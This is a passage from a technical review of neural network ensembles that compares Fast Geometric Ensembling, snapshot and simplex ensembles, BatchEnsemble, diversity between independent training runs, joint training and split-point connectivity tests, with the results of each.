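where $\alpha_0$ is the starting value and $u$ is the fraction of the cycle completed. The network converges, the method saves a copy, and the learning rate jumps back to $\alpha_0$, which pushes the weights out of the region they had settled in. Cycles lasted 40 or 50 epochs on the CIFAR datasets, and each run had five or six of them.

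On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-164, consecutive FGE copies are about 7 apart in weight space, while consecutive snapshots are about 40 apart. Garipov and colleagues argue from their curve experiments that short steps are enough. Short steps also take less time, so a run can produce more copies in the same number of epochs.

Huang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100 show why the cycles matter. A single 100-layer DenseNet had an error of 19.25%, and an ensemble of copies saved from a run with an ordinary learning rate schedule did no better, at 19.30%. Starting each cycle from new random weights lowered the ensemble's error to 18.38%, and snapshots lowered it to 17.41%. New random weights should produce more varied networks, but 50 epochs is too short to train a network of this size well from scratch, whereas each snapshot cycle continues from the weights of the previous one.

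The number of cycles involves a similar compromise. With a 40-layer DenseNet and a fixed budget of 300 epochs, the error was 22.92% with two cycles, 21.93% with six, 21.89% with eight and 22.16% with ten. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, two cycles lowered the error of a ResNet-50 from 24.01% to 23.33%, but three cycles in the same 90 epochs lowered it only to 23.96%.

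Huang and colleagues also measured the error on straight lines between the last snapshot and the earlier ones. The error spiked in the middle of most lines, so most of the earlier snapshots were outside the final network's basin. With an ordinary learning-rate schedule, the last two copies saved before the end were in the same low-error region as the final network, and the late copies' predictions were highly correlated. Huang and colleagues concluded that copies from one minimum probably add little diversity. FGE suggests that this conclusion is too broad, because averaging the predictions of its copies helps even though there is no barrier between consecutive copies. The late copies in the ordinary run may be so alike because the learning rate was too low for the weights to move much.

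### Results at equal training cost

Garipov and colleagues compared FGE with independent training at equal numbers of training epochs. One budget is the number of epochs needed to train a single network, which is 150 for ResNet-164 and 200 for the other two architectures. The table gives test error in percent. "Ind." is an ensemble of one, two or three independently trained networks.

| Network and data | Ind., 1 budget | FGE, 1 budget | Ind., 2 budgets | FGE, 2 budgets | Ind., 3 budgets | FGE, 3 budgets |
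|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 27.4 | 25.7 | 25.28 | 24.11 | 24.45 | 23.54 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 21.5 | 20.2 | 19.04 | 18.67 | 18.59 | 18.21 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 19.2 | 17.7 | 17.48 | 16.95 | 17.01 | 16.88 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 6.75 | 6.48 | 5.89 | 5.82 | 5.90 | 5.66 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-10 | 4.72 | 4.54 | 4.10 | 4.21 | 3.77 | 3.98 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3.82 | 3.65 | 3.40 | 3.38 | 3.31 | 3.52 |

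FGE wins 15 of the 18 comparisons with independent training, including all nine on CIFAR-100. It also beats Snapshot Ensembles in all 18, although sometimes by very little. The three comparisons it loses to independent training are all on CIFAR-10 with two or three budgets. For ResNet-164 with three budgets, FGE has an error of 3.98%, against 3.77% for three independent networks. Some of its wins are also tiny, such as 3.38% against 3.40% for the Wide ResNet, a difference of two test images out of 10,000.

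The advantage of FGE usually shrinks as the budget grows. For the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, it falls from 1.5 percentage points with one budget to 0.5 with two and 0.1 with three. With one budget, FGE is compared with a single network, so any useful diversity gives it an advantage, whereas with three budgets it is compared with another ensemble.

With two or three budgets, Garipov and colleagues repeated the whole procedure from new random weights and pooled all the copies, so those results also don't measure what FGE can do from one starting point. The ensembles combine differences between copies from one run with differences between separate runs. For ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, moving around near one trained network in a single FGE run lowers the error from a single network's 21.5% to 20.2%, and adding two runs from new random weights lowers it to 18.21%.

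For the same training compute, FGE also needs more compute at test time than independent training. With three training budgets on VGG-16, FGE averages 66 networks and independent training averages three. The individual FGE networks are slightly less accurate than fully trained ones (78.0% against 78.5% for ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100) and agree with each other more often, but FGE compensates by averaging more of them.

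The figures in the table can't be compared directly with those for the 50-network curve ensemble. For the curves, Garipov and colleagues used a TensorFlow version of ResNet-164 whose single-network test error on CIFAR-100 was about 24.4%. For FGE they used a different version in PyTorch, which applies normalisation and ReLU before each convolution and had a single-network error of 21.5%. FGE's error of 20.2% is lower than the curve ensemble's 20.7%, but FGE started from a much better network.

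FGE can also improve on a pretrained network. Training a ResNet-50 with an ImageNet error of 23.87% for five more epochs produced an ensemble of four networks, including the original, with an error of 23.31%.

In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) proposed comparing methods like these by their deep ensemble equivalent, the number of independently trained networks whose ensemble would perform as well. They found that most popular methods, with dozens of forward passes, were equivalent to only a few independent networks. Their comparison ignores training time, which is the main advantage of FGE and Snapshot Ensembles. It uses the best temperature for each method, because changing the temperature alone can change how the methods rank by test loss. Garipov and colleagues' comparison of a rescaled curve ensemble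 (20.7%) with three independent networks (21.01%) could have a similar problem if only the curve ensemble had its logits rescaled.

### Low-loss regions with more dimensions

FGE follows one path away from a mode, but the low-loss region around the mode may be much broader. In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) looked for low-loss regions in the shape of a simplex. A simplex is the set of all weighted averages of a few points, called its vertices. It is a line segment for two vertices, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

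Their method adds one vertex at a time. The existing vertices stay fixed while training moves the new one to minimise

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{h=1}^{5} L(\phi_h) - \lambda \log V,$$

where $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_5$ are weight vectors drawn at random from the simplex, $L$ is the training loss and $V$ is the volume of the simplex. The first term keeps the loss low throughout the region, and the second rewards a larger region. Without the second term, the new vertex could stay next to the old ones, where the loss is already low.

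Benton and colleagues first used this method to connect separately trained modes. For two VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, they could add ten connecting vertices before the volume collapsed from a peak of about $10^5$ to about $10^{-4}$. All the networks they sampled from these regions had training accuracy above 98%. They concluded that the low-loss region has at least ten dimensions, which is very few for a network with millions of weights.

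Sampling from those large regions produced poor ensembles. Networks drawn from simplexes that connect several modes gave small improvements at best, and the best configurations generally had the fewest modes and connecting vertices. The larger volume in weight space didn't add a useful amount of functional diversity.

Benton and colleagues got better results by training several networks independently, growing a separate small simplex from each one, and averaging the predictions of networks sampled from all the simplexes. An ensemble of three independent VGG-16 networks had an error of about 6.2% on CIFAR-10, and growing a triangle from each network lowered this to about 5.7%. Each new vertex took 10 epochs, compared with 200 for a new network, so the triangles added only 60 epochs to the original 600. At test time, the method needs much more computation because it averages the predictions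 of at least 25 sampled networks instead of three.

Like FGE at larger budgets, this ensemble combines variety within a region with variety between separate runs. The improvement from 6.2% to 5.7% isolates the effect of variety within a region, because both ensembles start from three independent networks.

The gains were much smaller for an image transformer pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The simplex grown from it had a volume of about $10^{-21}$, and the resulting ensemble was slightly more accurate than a deep ensemble but had a slightly worse test loss. Benton and colleagues suspected that transformers are hard to train without much more data. Volumes are not directly comparable between architectures, but networks in such a small region have little room to differ.

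### Training a whole line in one run

In the methods so far, training first finds a good network and then explores around it. Wortsman, Horton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Neural Network Subspaces*, trained the region itself from the start. For a line, the procedure is:

1. Set two endpoints, $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$, to different random weights.
2. For each batch, draw $\alpha$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and run the batch through the network with weights $(1-\alpha)\omega_1 + \alpha\omega_2$.
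3. Find the gradient of the loss for that network. Use it to update both endpoints, multiplied by $1-\alpha$ for $\omega_1$ and by $\alpha$ for $\omega_2$.
4. Add a penalty, $\beta\cos^2(\omega_1, \omega_2)$, that pushes the two endpoints towards a cosine similarity of zero.

Wortsman and colleagues chose a cosine similarity of zero to match the weight vectors of separate training runs. In the two-weight model, the solutions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are already linearly connected and at right angles to each other, as the method requires.

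Without the penalty, the endpoints of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet ended up 40 apart, and ensembles of networks from the line were not very accurate. With the penalty, the endpoints were about 127 apart, compared with about 173 for independently trained networks. Starting both endpoints from the same weights made little difference to their final distance, so the separation in this method comes mainly from the penalty.

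The two networks near opposite ends of the line came from a single training run, and their ensemble approached, matched or sometimes exceeded the performance of an ensemble of two independent networks. Wortsman and colleagues also trained a simplex with six endpoints and made an ensemble of six networks drawn from it at random. This was less accurate than an ensemble of just two networks from opposite ends of a line, presumably because random points in a simplex tend to lie closer together than its corners do.

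A variant of the method that draws a separate $\alpha$ for each layer produced a more accurate network at the midpoint of the line, but less accurate ensembles of networks from the line. The best region for a single averaged network is therefore not necessarily the best one for an ensemble.

In their most important experiment for the geometry, Wortsman and colleagues tested whether networks need a loss barrier between them to be as diverse as independent ones. They trained a line of Wide ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet for 300 epochs instead of the usual 100, and took two networks just beyond its ends, at $\alpha = -0.05$ and $\alpha = 1.05$. Each was no more accurate than an ordinary network trained for 100 epochs, but their ensemble was more accurate than an ensemble of two such networks. Since individual accuracy can't explain the difference, the two must have complemented each other at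 least as well as independent networks do, even though they are linearly connected.

This result shows that two large networks can be functionally diverse without a loss barrier between them, as in the two-weight model. It comes from one architecture with three times the normal training, and it doesn't show that ordinary training finds such pairs.

Networks on the same line also differed in accuracy on images unlike the training data. Some that were about equally accurate on clean ImageNet photographs lost different amounts of accuracy when the photographs had added snow or altered contrast.

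### Predicting the output of a network on the curve

All of these ensembles need a forward pass for every member. In *Traversing Between Modes in Function Space for Fast Ensembling*, Yun, Lee and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid some of these passes. They trained Bezier curves between independently trained networks, then trained a small "bridge" network to predict the output of the network at each curve's midpoint. If the bridge is accurate enough, its output can stand in for another ensemble member's.

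A bridge takes as input the last hidden layer's output from a network that the ensemble already runs, so it doesn't process the image itself. A type I bridge uses these features from one endpoint, and a type II bridge uses them from both. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the bridge's prediction and the midpoint network's actual output.

Yun and colleagues tested type I bridges on Tiny ImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes. A single ResNet-34 was 62.66% accurate. One small bridge raised this to 64.58% with 5% more computation per prediction, and three raised it to 65.82% with 15% more. An ensemble of two networks reached 65.54% with twice the computation. The gains were smaller on ImageNet. Three small bridges raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.85% to 76.69%, while an ensemble of two independent networks reached 77.12%. Three larger bridges reached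 77.48% with 58% more computation.

Type II bridges can extend an existing ensemble. On Tiny ImageNet, an ensemble of four networks had an accuracy of 67.50%. Adding one small bridge raised it to 67.86%, almost the same as adding a fifth network (67.90%), and the bridge used about 6% as much computation as the fifth network.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the curve. Yun and colleagues checked whether each bridge matched the midpoint of its own curve better than bridges trained for other curves did. On ImageNet, the type II bridge had an $R^2$ score (1 for a perfect match) of 0.920 against its target, while bridges for other curves scored 0.898. The bridges have learned something specific to their curve, but most of the match isn't specific to it.

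A type I bridge also takes as input only features that the first network already computes, so it can't add information missing from them. Part of its benefit may come from learning to imitate a better network. Training a single ResNet-34 to copy the predictions of a two-network ensemble, known as knowledge distillation, gave 64.71% accuracy with no extra computation per prediction, about the same accuracy as adding one small bridge. The bridge had a much lower calibrated test loss, 1.478 against 1.629 for the distilled network.

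Bridges save computation only at prediction time. Someone still has to train the independent networks, the curves between them and the bridges.

### BatchEnsemble and the loss of diversity

Other methods store several members inside one network from the start. BatchEnsemble, which Wen, Tran and Ba introduced in 2020, gives every layer one shared weight matrix $W$ and gives each member $i$ two short vectors, $r_i$ and $s_i$. The member's own weights are

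$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^\top,$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. The weight in row $a$ and column $b$ is therefore the shared weight multiplied by the $a$th entry of $r_i$ and the $b$th entry of $s_i$. For a ResNet-18 with four members, this takes 11.22 million parameters, compared with 11.17 million for one network and 44.71 million for four.

In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) tested whether BatchEnsemble's members are different functions. They trained four members of a small network on handwritten digits and measured how much the members disagreed on normal test digits, corrupted digits and pictures of clothing. Disagreement was close to zero on all three for BatchEnsemble and substantial for a deep ensemble. The cosine similarity between the BatchEnsemble members' weights was close to 1.

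The same pattern appeared with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The table also includes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the members' predictions differ. It is the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions, and it is zero when all members give the same probabilities.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Test loss | Divergence between members |
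|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1 | 0.237 | – |
| BatchEnsemble, 4 members | 93.8 | 0.230 | 0.002 |
| Deep ensemble, 4 members | 95.2 | 0.152 | 0.037 |

On heavily corrupted images, the divergence was 0.008 for BatchEnsemble and 0.176 for the deep ensemble, and BatchEnsemble was slightly less accurate than a single network. When every member saw every training example, BatchEnsemble took 61 minutes to train, compared with 75 for the deep ensemble and 15 for one network.

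Zamyatin and colleagues also proved that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small part of the weight space open to a deep ensemble. Dividing one member's weight matrix by another's, entry by entry, gives a matrix of rank 1, meaning that its rows are all multiples of one another. Two unrelated weight matrices almost never give such a result. This proof alone is little evidence about diversity, because the zero-loss line in the two-weight model is also a vanishingly small part of the plane and yet contains very different functions. The measured disagreement is much stronger evidence.

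The main uncertainty is whether the result holds at larger scale. Zamyatin and colleagues trained their ResNet-18 for 75 epochs, while Wen and colleagues had reported better results with wider, deeper networks trained for 250 to 375 epochs. But Yun and colleagues' experiments on Tiny ImageNet also suggest that the method is weak. Their BatchEnsemble versions of ResNet-34, with two to four members, reached accuracies of 61.4% to 62.4%, slightly below the 62.7% of a single network.

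## How much separate runs disagree, compared with one run

Ensembles built around one trained network lose much of their advantage once the training budget allows several independent runs. To explain this, Fort and colleagues examined the networks' predictions, testing their hypothesis that separate runs reach different functions while a single run, and samples drawn around it, stay close to one function.

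A Bayesian neural network averages its predictions over a probability distribution on its weights instead of using one weight vector. In theory, this distribution should cover every function that fits the training data well. In practice, deep ensembles tended to be more accurate than Bayesian networks and to give more reliable probabilities, especially on data unlike the training set. Fort and colleagues suspected that this was because the usual approximations to the distribution cover only the area around one solution.

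### One run, samples around it and separate runs

"Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective" reports experiments with three networks trained on CIFAR-10: two small convolutional networks with test accuracies of 64% and 71%, and a ResNet-20 with 90%. It repeats some of the experiments with a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

Checkpoints from the same run, which are copies of the weights saved at different times during training, were similar in both weights and predictions. Networks from separate runs had weight vectors almost at right angles to each other, and the predictions of every pair disagreed by roughly the same amount.

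Next, they generated new networks around each trained one in four ways:

1. **Random directions.** Move away from the trained weights in a random direction and record the networks at several distances.
2. **Dropout.** Switch off a random share of the neurons at test time.
3. **Diagonal Gaussian.** Find the mean and standard deviation of each weight over the last steps of training, then draw each weight independently from a normal distribution with those values.
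4. **Low-rank Gaussian.** Start from the same means, but vary the weights only along the few directions in which they varied most during those last steps.

Some of these methods produced more varied predictions than others, but their samples stayed near the run they came from and never overlapped with another run.

The differences were large on unfamiliar images. Fort and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. None of the ten CIFAR-10 classes fits these images, so every confident prediction is a mistake, and averaging the networks' predictions reduces the confidence only if the networks differ. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between five networks from each method.

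| Source of the five networks | Divergence on SVHN |
|---|---|
| Independent runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions from one solution | 0.155 |
| Checkpoints of one run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian (rank 5) | 0.087 |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 0.034 |

Fort and colleagues found that the predictions of independent runs diverged 2.5 times as much as those of checkpoints from one run and 11 times as much as those of diagonal Gaussian samples. Their formula adds up the members' distances from the mean prediction instead of averaging them, so these figures are not comparable with the divergences that Zamyatin and colleagues measured for BatchEnsemble.

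Averaging predictions over samples from one solution improved accuracy on CIFAR-10. Averaging over independent runs improved it more, and combining the two improved it most. The same held for corrupted images.

Cyclical stochastic gradient MCMC is designed to visit several modes in one run. It adds noise to training and repeatedly raises the learning rate to push the weights out of the region they have settled in. Fort and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with it for three cycles of 50 epochs on each CIFAR dataset. Networks from different cycles were quite diverse, but significantly less so than networks from independent runs. Similarly, the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) places Snapshot Ensembles, which also use long cycles, between deep ensembles and methods confined to one basin.

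Fort and colleagues also tested whether two networks joined by a low-loss path compute the same function. They started from points on the straight line between two separately trained networks and minimised the training loss from each, which gave a path of low loss. Accuracy was nearly constant along this path, but the predictions changed, and the networks at its two ends still computed different functions.

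### Disagreement at a given accuracy

Disagreement alone is a poor measure of useful diversity, because a network can disagree with another just by being wrong more often. Fort and colleagues therefore plotted each network's accuracy $a$ against the ratio of its disagreement with a reference network to its error rate $1-a$. At similar accuracy, independent runs were more diverse than samples from any of the four methods, and the gap was wider for harder datasets and stronger networks.

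To judge how much disagreement is possible, they worked out what would happen if two networks made unrelated errors. Let the networks have accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ on a problem with $C$ classes. If both are right about an image, they agree. If only one is right, they disagree. If both are wrong, they choose the same wrong class with probability $1/(C-1)$, assuming that all wrong classes are equally likely. The expected disagreement is therefore

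$$d = a_1(1-a_2) + (1-a_1)a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}.$$

At the other extreme, the second network is a noisy copy of the first and changes each of its predictions to a random other class with the same probability. If this lowers the accuracy from $a_1$ to $a_2$, the two disagree on a share

$$d = \frac{(C-1)(a_1 - a_2)}{C a_1 - 1}$$

of the images. For example, take ten classes and accuracies of 90% and 85%. A noisy copy would disagree with the original on 5.6% of images, and a network with unrelated errors on 23.3%.

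Real samples around a solution lie between these extremes, because the solution's wrong predictions change more easily than its correct ones. In the model that best fitted samples around a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, a perturbation that changes 5% of the correct predictions changes about 52% of the wrong ones.

Garipov and colleagues reported figures that allow the same comparison for FGE, which collects its members in short learning-rate cycles near the end of one run. For two independent ResNet-164 networks on CIFAR-100, each 78.5% accurate, the limit for unrelated errors is

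$$2(0.785)(0.215) + (0.215)^2\,\tfrac{98}{99} \approx 0.383.$$

| Pair of ResNet-164 networks | Accuracy | Disagreement | Limit for unrelated errors | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 78.5% | 19.97% | 38.3% | 52% |
| Two members of one FGE run | 78.0% | 14.57% | 39.1% | 37% |

Dividing disagreement by the error rate, as Fort and colleagues do, gives 0.93 for the independent networks and 0.66 for the FGE members. The independent networks are clearly more diverse by either measure. But the FGE members disagree 73% as often as the independent networks, so a single run can move quite far from its first solution if the learning rate rises again. Fort and colleagues' hypothesis is better read as describing a difference of degree than a strict division.

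Even independent networks reach only about half of the limit, largely because the formula treats all images as equally hard. Jordan (*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, 2023) trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. Their average accuracy was 94.4%, but only 36.2% of them classified one particular test image correctly. When the same images are hard for independently trained networks, the networks will often be wrong together.

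Jordan also gives a short proof of a more realistic benchmark. For one image, let $q_c$ be the share of training runs that predict class $c$. Two random runs agree with probability $\sum_c q_c^2$. Suppose the runs are calibrated as a group, meaning that when a share $q_c$ of runs predicts class $c$, the image belongs to $c$ with probability $q_c$. A random run is then also right with probability $\sum_c q_c^2$, so the expected disagreement between two runs equals their error rate.

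The independent ResNet-164 networks come close to this, with 19.97% disagreement and 21.5% error. The FGE members have a similar error rate, 22.0%, but only 14.57% disagreement. By this measure, independent training gives about as much disagreement as expected at that accuracy, and the shortfall in diversity is mainly among the FGE members.

The evidence in this section comes from classifiers, and other kinds of network may behave differently. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026), a study of diffusion model ensembles, cites earlier evidence that diffusion models tend to converge to similar functions even when they start from different weights.

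### Initial weights against data order

Fort and colleagues varied the initial weights and the order of the training data separately and found that each made predictions differ between runs. The initial weights had the larger effect, though data order mattered more at higher learning rates than at lower ones. When they fixed both, runs on Google's TPU chips gave identical predictions, but runs on a graphics processor still differed slightly because its arithmetic isn't exactly repeatable.

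Researchers disagree about which source of randomness matters more. Jordan lists one study that agrees with Fort and colleagues and another that found data order more important. Jordan also notes that Fort and colleagues used a learning rate below the best value. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that all sources of randomness had similar effects, and that changing a single bit of the initial weights was enough to produce a very different training result.

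Jordan's experiments suggest that the length of training explains part of the conflict. He gave the initial weights, the data order and the data augmentation (random changes to the training images) separate seeds. After 4 epochs, the standard deviation of test accuracy between runs was 0.45 percentage points when all three varied and 0.38 when only the initial weights did. After 64 epochs, the figures were 0.160 and 0.158, and varying only the data order or only the augmentation also produced about as much variation as varying all three.

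These figures measure variation in accuracy, but equally accurate networks can make different mistakes. In a second experiment, which measured disagreement directly, Jordan multiplied one randomly chosen weight by 1.001 at the start of training and left everything else unchanged. After 128 epochs, the changed network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test images on average, compared with 5.19% for two networks with entirely different seeds. In short training runs, changing one weight produced 7.0% to 7.5% disagreement and new seeds produced about 8.5%.

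Different initial weights can make an ensemble diverse, but long training amplifies almost any early difference to the same level of disagreement. The effect of a low learning rate in Fort and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this, since smaller steps give the differences caused by data order less chance to grow. Split-point experiments can test how early the difference has to arise.

The same pattern appears in measures other than disagreement. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) found that ensembles were about equally well calibrated whether their members differed in initial weights, data order or training data. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that initial weights and data order affected accuracy on unfamiliar data to a similar degree, but neither affected it on familiar data. Jordan saw the same contrast between familiar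 and unfamiliar data in 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. He estimated that their true accuracy varied by a standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches.

Image generators may be an exception. *The FID Lottery* (2026) measured how much the quality score of generated images varied between runs of models whose training also adds random noise to the images. Varying only the noise reproduced 77% of the full standard deviation, varying only the initial weights 67%, and varying only the data order 51%.

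### Training for more diversity

Random seeds produce diversity as a by-product, so an obvious next step is to add it to the training objective. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) describes the need for this in large models as a matter of debate. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested it on 574 ensembles, using four different measures of diversity. One of the measures is the mean loss of the members minus the loss of the ensemble, which for squared error is the spread term in Krogh and Vedelsby's identity. The training objective is then

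$$\text{mean member loss} - \beta \times \text{diversity}.$$

With $\beta = 0$, each network trains independently. Positive values encourage diversity, negative values discourage it, and $\beta = 1$ gives the loss of the ensemble.

The effect of encouraging or discouraging diversity depended on the size of the networks. Encouraging it improved 73% of the 86 ensembles of small networks, such as ResNet-8, but worsened 61% of the 134 ensembles of large networks and made no significant difference to another 29%. Discouraging it worsened 56% of the small-network ensembles, while 74% of the large-network ensembles did as well or better. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks reached 71.49% accuracy with independent training, 71.10% with $\beta = 0.5$ and 70.16% with $\beta = 0.9$.

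Abe and colleagues attribute this to the fact that most of a large network's predictions are confident and correct. Suppose four members each give the right class a probability of 99%. The ensemble's loss is 0.01, and the members can differ much only if some become less certain. If one of them drops to 59%, the average falls to 89% and the loss rises to 0.12. More disagreement would help on the images that the ensemble gets wrong, but the training objective can't target those images because they aren't known in advance. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble already correctly classified most of the test images on which diversity had increased most.

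If this explanation is right, ensembles of large networks should tolerate more diversity when they predict numbers, because an overestimate by one member can cancel an underestimate by another. Abe and colleagues confirmed that such ensembles can benefit from diversity. They also found that diversity did less harm to ensembles of classifiers trained with a loss that discourages extreme confidence.

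Combining different architectures can also add diversity without making any member worse. Abe and colleagues built more than 1,000 ensembles of four networks from a pool of trained models. When members were equally strong, ensembles that mixed architectures did slightly better than ensembles of a single architecture. Choosing stronger members helped far more, even though stronger networks made more similar predictions.

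Yunis tried several diversity objectives on language models. He trained ensembles of six small transformers on simple children's stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia, which has similar vocabulary but different topics. The members trained one after another, and each new one had an extra incentive to differ from a randomly chosen earlier member. The incentives were of three kinds:

- **Internal representations.** Penalise the new network if its hidden layers treat the same pairs of inputs as similar.
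- **Outputs.** Reward the new network for giving different probabilities.
- **Difficult words.** Give more weight to words that the earlier network predicted wrongly or with little confidence.

Six networks that differed only in their seeds had a test loss of 7.68, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The representation objectives gave losses between 7.69 and 7.72, and the output objectives gave losses between 7.66 and 7.69. Putting extra weight on difficult words gave 7.65 or 7.66. None of these differs meaningfully from the result from changing only the seed.

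The representation objective failed even though it made the hidden layers less similar. Yunis found that the gradients of the ordinary prediction loss were as similar between ensemble members as before, which suggests that the networks had changed their internal representations without much changing how they used them.

The test is limited because none of these ensembles predicted Wikipedia text well; a loss of 7.68 corresponds to a perplexity of over 2,000. A diversity objective might be more useful for models that predict the test data better.

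The representation objective did work on images. Yunis trained ResNet-18 networks on small ImageNet pictures, then froze them and trained a linear classifier for CIFAR-100 on their combined features. Accuracy rose from 29.8% with random seeds to 35.7% with the objective. The gain is large, but it reflects the useful information in the members' combined features. An ordinary ensemble averages its members' predictions instead, so the gain may not carry over.

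### Training the averaged output

With $\beta = 1$, the members train jointly to minimise the loss of their averaged prediction, which is the quantity that matters at test time. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues, 2023) reports that joint training did worse than independent training for all eight architectures tested on ImageNet. Five ResNet-18 networks reached 68.10% accuracy when trained independently and 62.74% when trained jointly. For three DenseNets, the figures were 70.62% and 60.81%.

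Jeffares and colleagues explain that members learn to make large errors in opposite directions, which they call learner collusion. The same thing happened in the two-weight model, where the more extreme pair of solutions had a much larger spread but the same ensemble error. The extra diversity does not improve the ensemble, and on new data the errors may no longer cancel.

They looked for signs of it in ensembles trained on four regression datasets. As $\beta$ approached 1, diversity grew sharply, often far exceeding the ensemble's error. Subtracting a constant offset from each member's predictions, chosen so that the ensemble's output didn't change, typically removed about half of the diversity. Leaving out some members at test time also hurt performance much more than it did for independently trained ensembles. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, joint training led to a larger gap between training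 and test loss.

In a later study of speech decoding, *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*, Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026) reported a success for joint training. They trained networks to identify what a person was hearing from magnetic recordings of brain activity. A single recording is very noisy, so they grouped 10 or 100 recordings of the same sound, ran each through the same network, averaged the logits and trained on the loss of that average.

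This method was best in six of seven settings. In telling 39 speech sounds apart with 100 recordings per group, its accuracy averaged over the classes was 64.1%. Averaging the recordings before feeding them to the network gave 56.5%, and training on single recordings and averaging the predictions only at test time gave 11.3%. Some of its other leads were tiny, such as 79.1% against 79.0%. In the seventh setting, where a person imagined digits, averaging only at test time was best, with 52.6% against 41.8%.

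Özdogan and colleagues argue that this casts doubt on learner collusion as an explanation. They point out that when members shift their predictions in opposite directions and the average stays the same, diversity rises by exactly as much as the members' mean loss, so the joint loss doesn't reward the shift. But the joint loss doesn't penalise the shift either. Any $\beta$ below 1 does, because the objective then still includes some of the members' own loss. This fits Jeffares and colleagues' finding that diversity stays low for most values of $\beta$ and grows sharply only near 1.

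The speech experiment also differs from an ensemble in that all the recordings pass through one set of weights. This makes collusion harder, because the network can't add a constant offset to one prediction and subtract it from another. Separate networks can, and such offsets accounted for about half of the diversity in Jeffares and colleagues' jointly trained ensembles. The shared network's success is therefore weak evidence that separate networks won't collude.

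It does show that diversity learned from a joint objective can carry over to new data. Abe and colleagues' results suggest why it might do so here. After ordinary training on single recordings, the network gave its preferred speech sound an average probability of only 8%, so it had few confident, correct predictions to lose. Training on averaged logits raised this to 66%. The network's low confidence on a single noisy recording resembles that of a member of a small-network ensemble, the kind of ensemble that usually gained from more diversity. Jointly training separate networks on the same recordings would test whether the noise or the shared weights made the difference, but Özdogan and colleagues did not do this.

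## How training runs part and why they stay apart

Low-loss paths connect the solutions of separate training runs, but the runs don't converge to the same function by drifting along these paths. An explanation has to cover how the runs diverge and what keeps them apart afterward.

### The split-point test

The standard way to find out when two runs part is to let them share the start of training. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, introduced the procedure:

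1. Train one network from random initial weights for $k$ steps.
2. Make two copies and train both to the end, each with its own data order and its own random changes to the images.
3. Measure the barrier between the two final networks at 30 evenly spaced points, using classification error instead of loss.

Frankle and colleagues called a network stable at split point $k$ if the barrier was below two percentage points, roughly the rise in error that Garipov and Draxler had seen on their curved paths. Each figure is an average over three sets of initial weights with three data orders each.

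With a split at step 0, the copies share their initial weights and nothing else. Only LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, was stable in this case. For the larger networks, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing. All of them became stable at some later split point:

| Network and data | Stable from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | step 0 | 0% |
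| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

These figures are for test error. On training error, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 didn't become stable at any split point that Frankle and colleagues tried.

A late split also leaves the copies less time to move apart, which could explain the whole pattern. To check, Frankle and colleagues restarted the learning rate schedule after the split and trained the copies for the full number of steps, however late the split came. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the barriers were indistinguishable from those without the restart, so they depend on the state of the weights at the split rather than the training time remaining.

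Yao and colleagues note that linear connectivity is common only when two networks share early training or when someone reorders the neurons of one to match the other.

### A single changed weight

In Frankle and colleagues' test, the copies see different data at every step after the split, so the test doesn't show how small a disturbance can separate them. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) disturbed one copy once, then trained both with the same data, the same image augmentations and deterministic arithmetic, so that without the disturbance the two copies finish identical.

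They used two kinds of disturbance: an extra gradient step on a random batch, and random noise added to all the weights. They scaled both relative to the size of the network's random initial weights.

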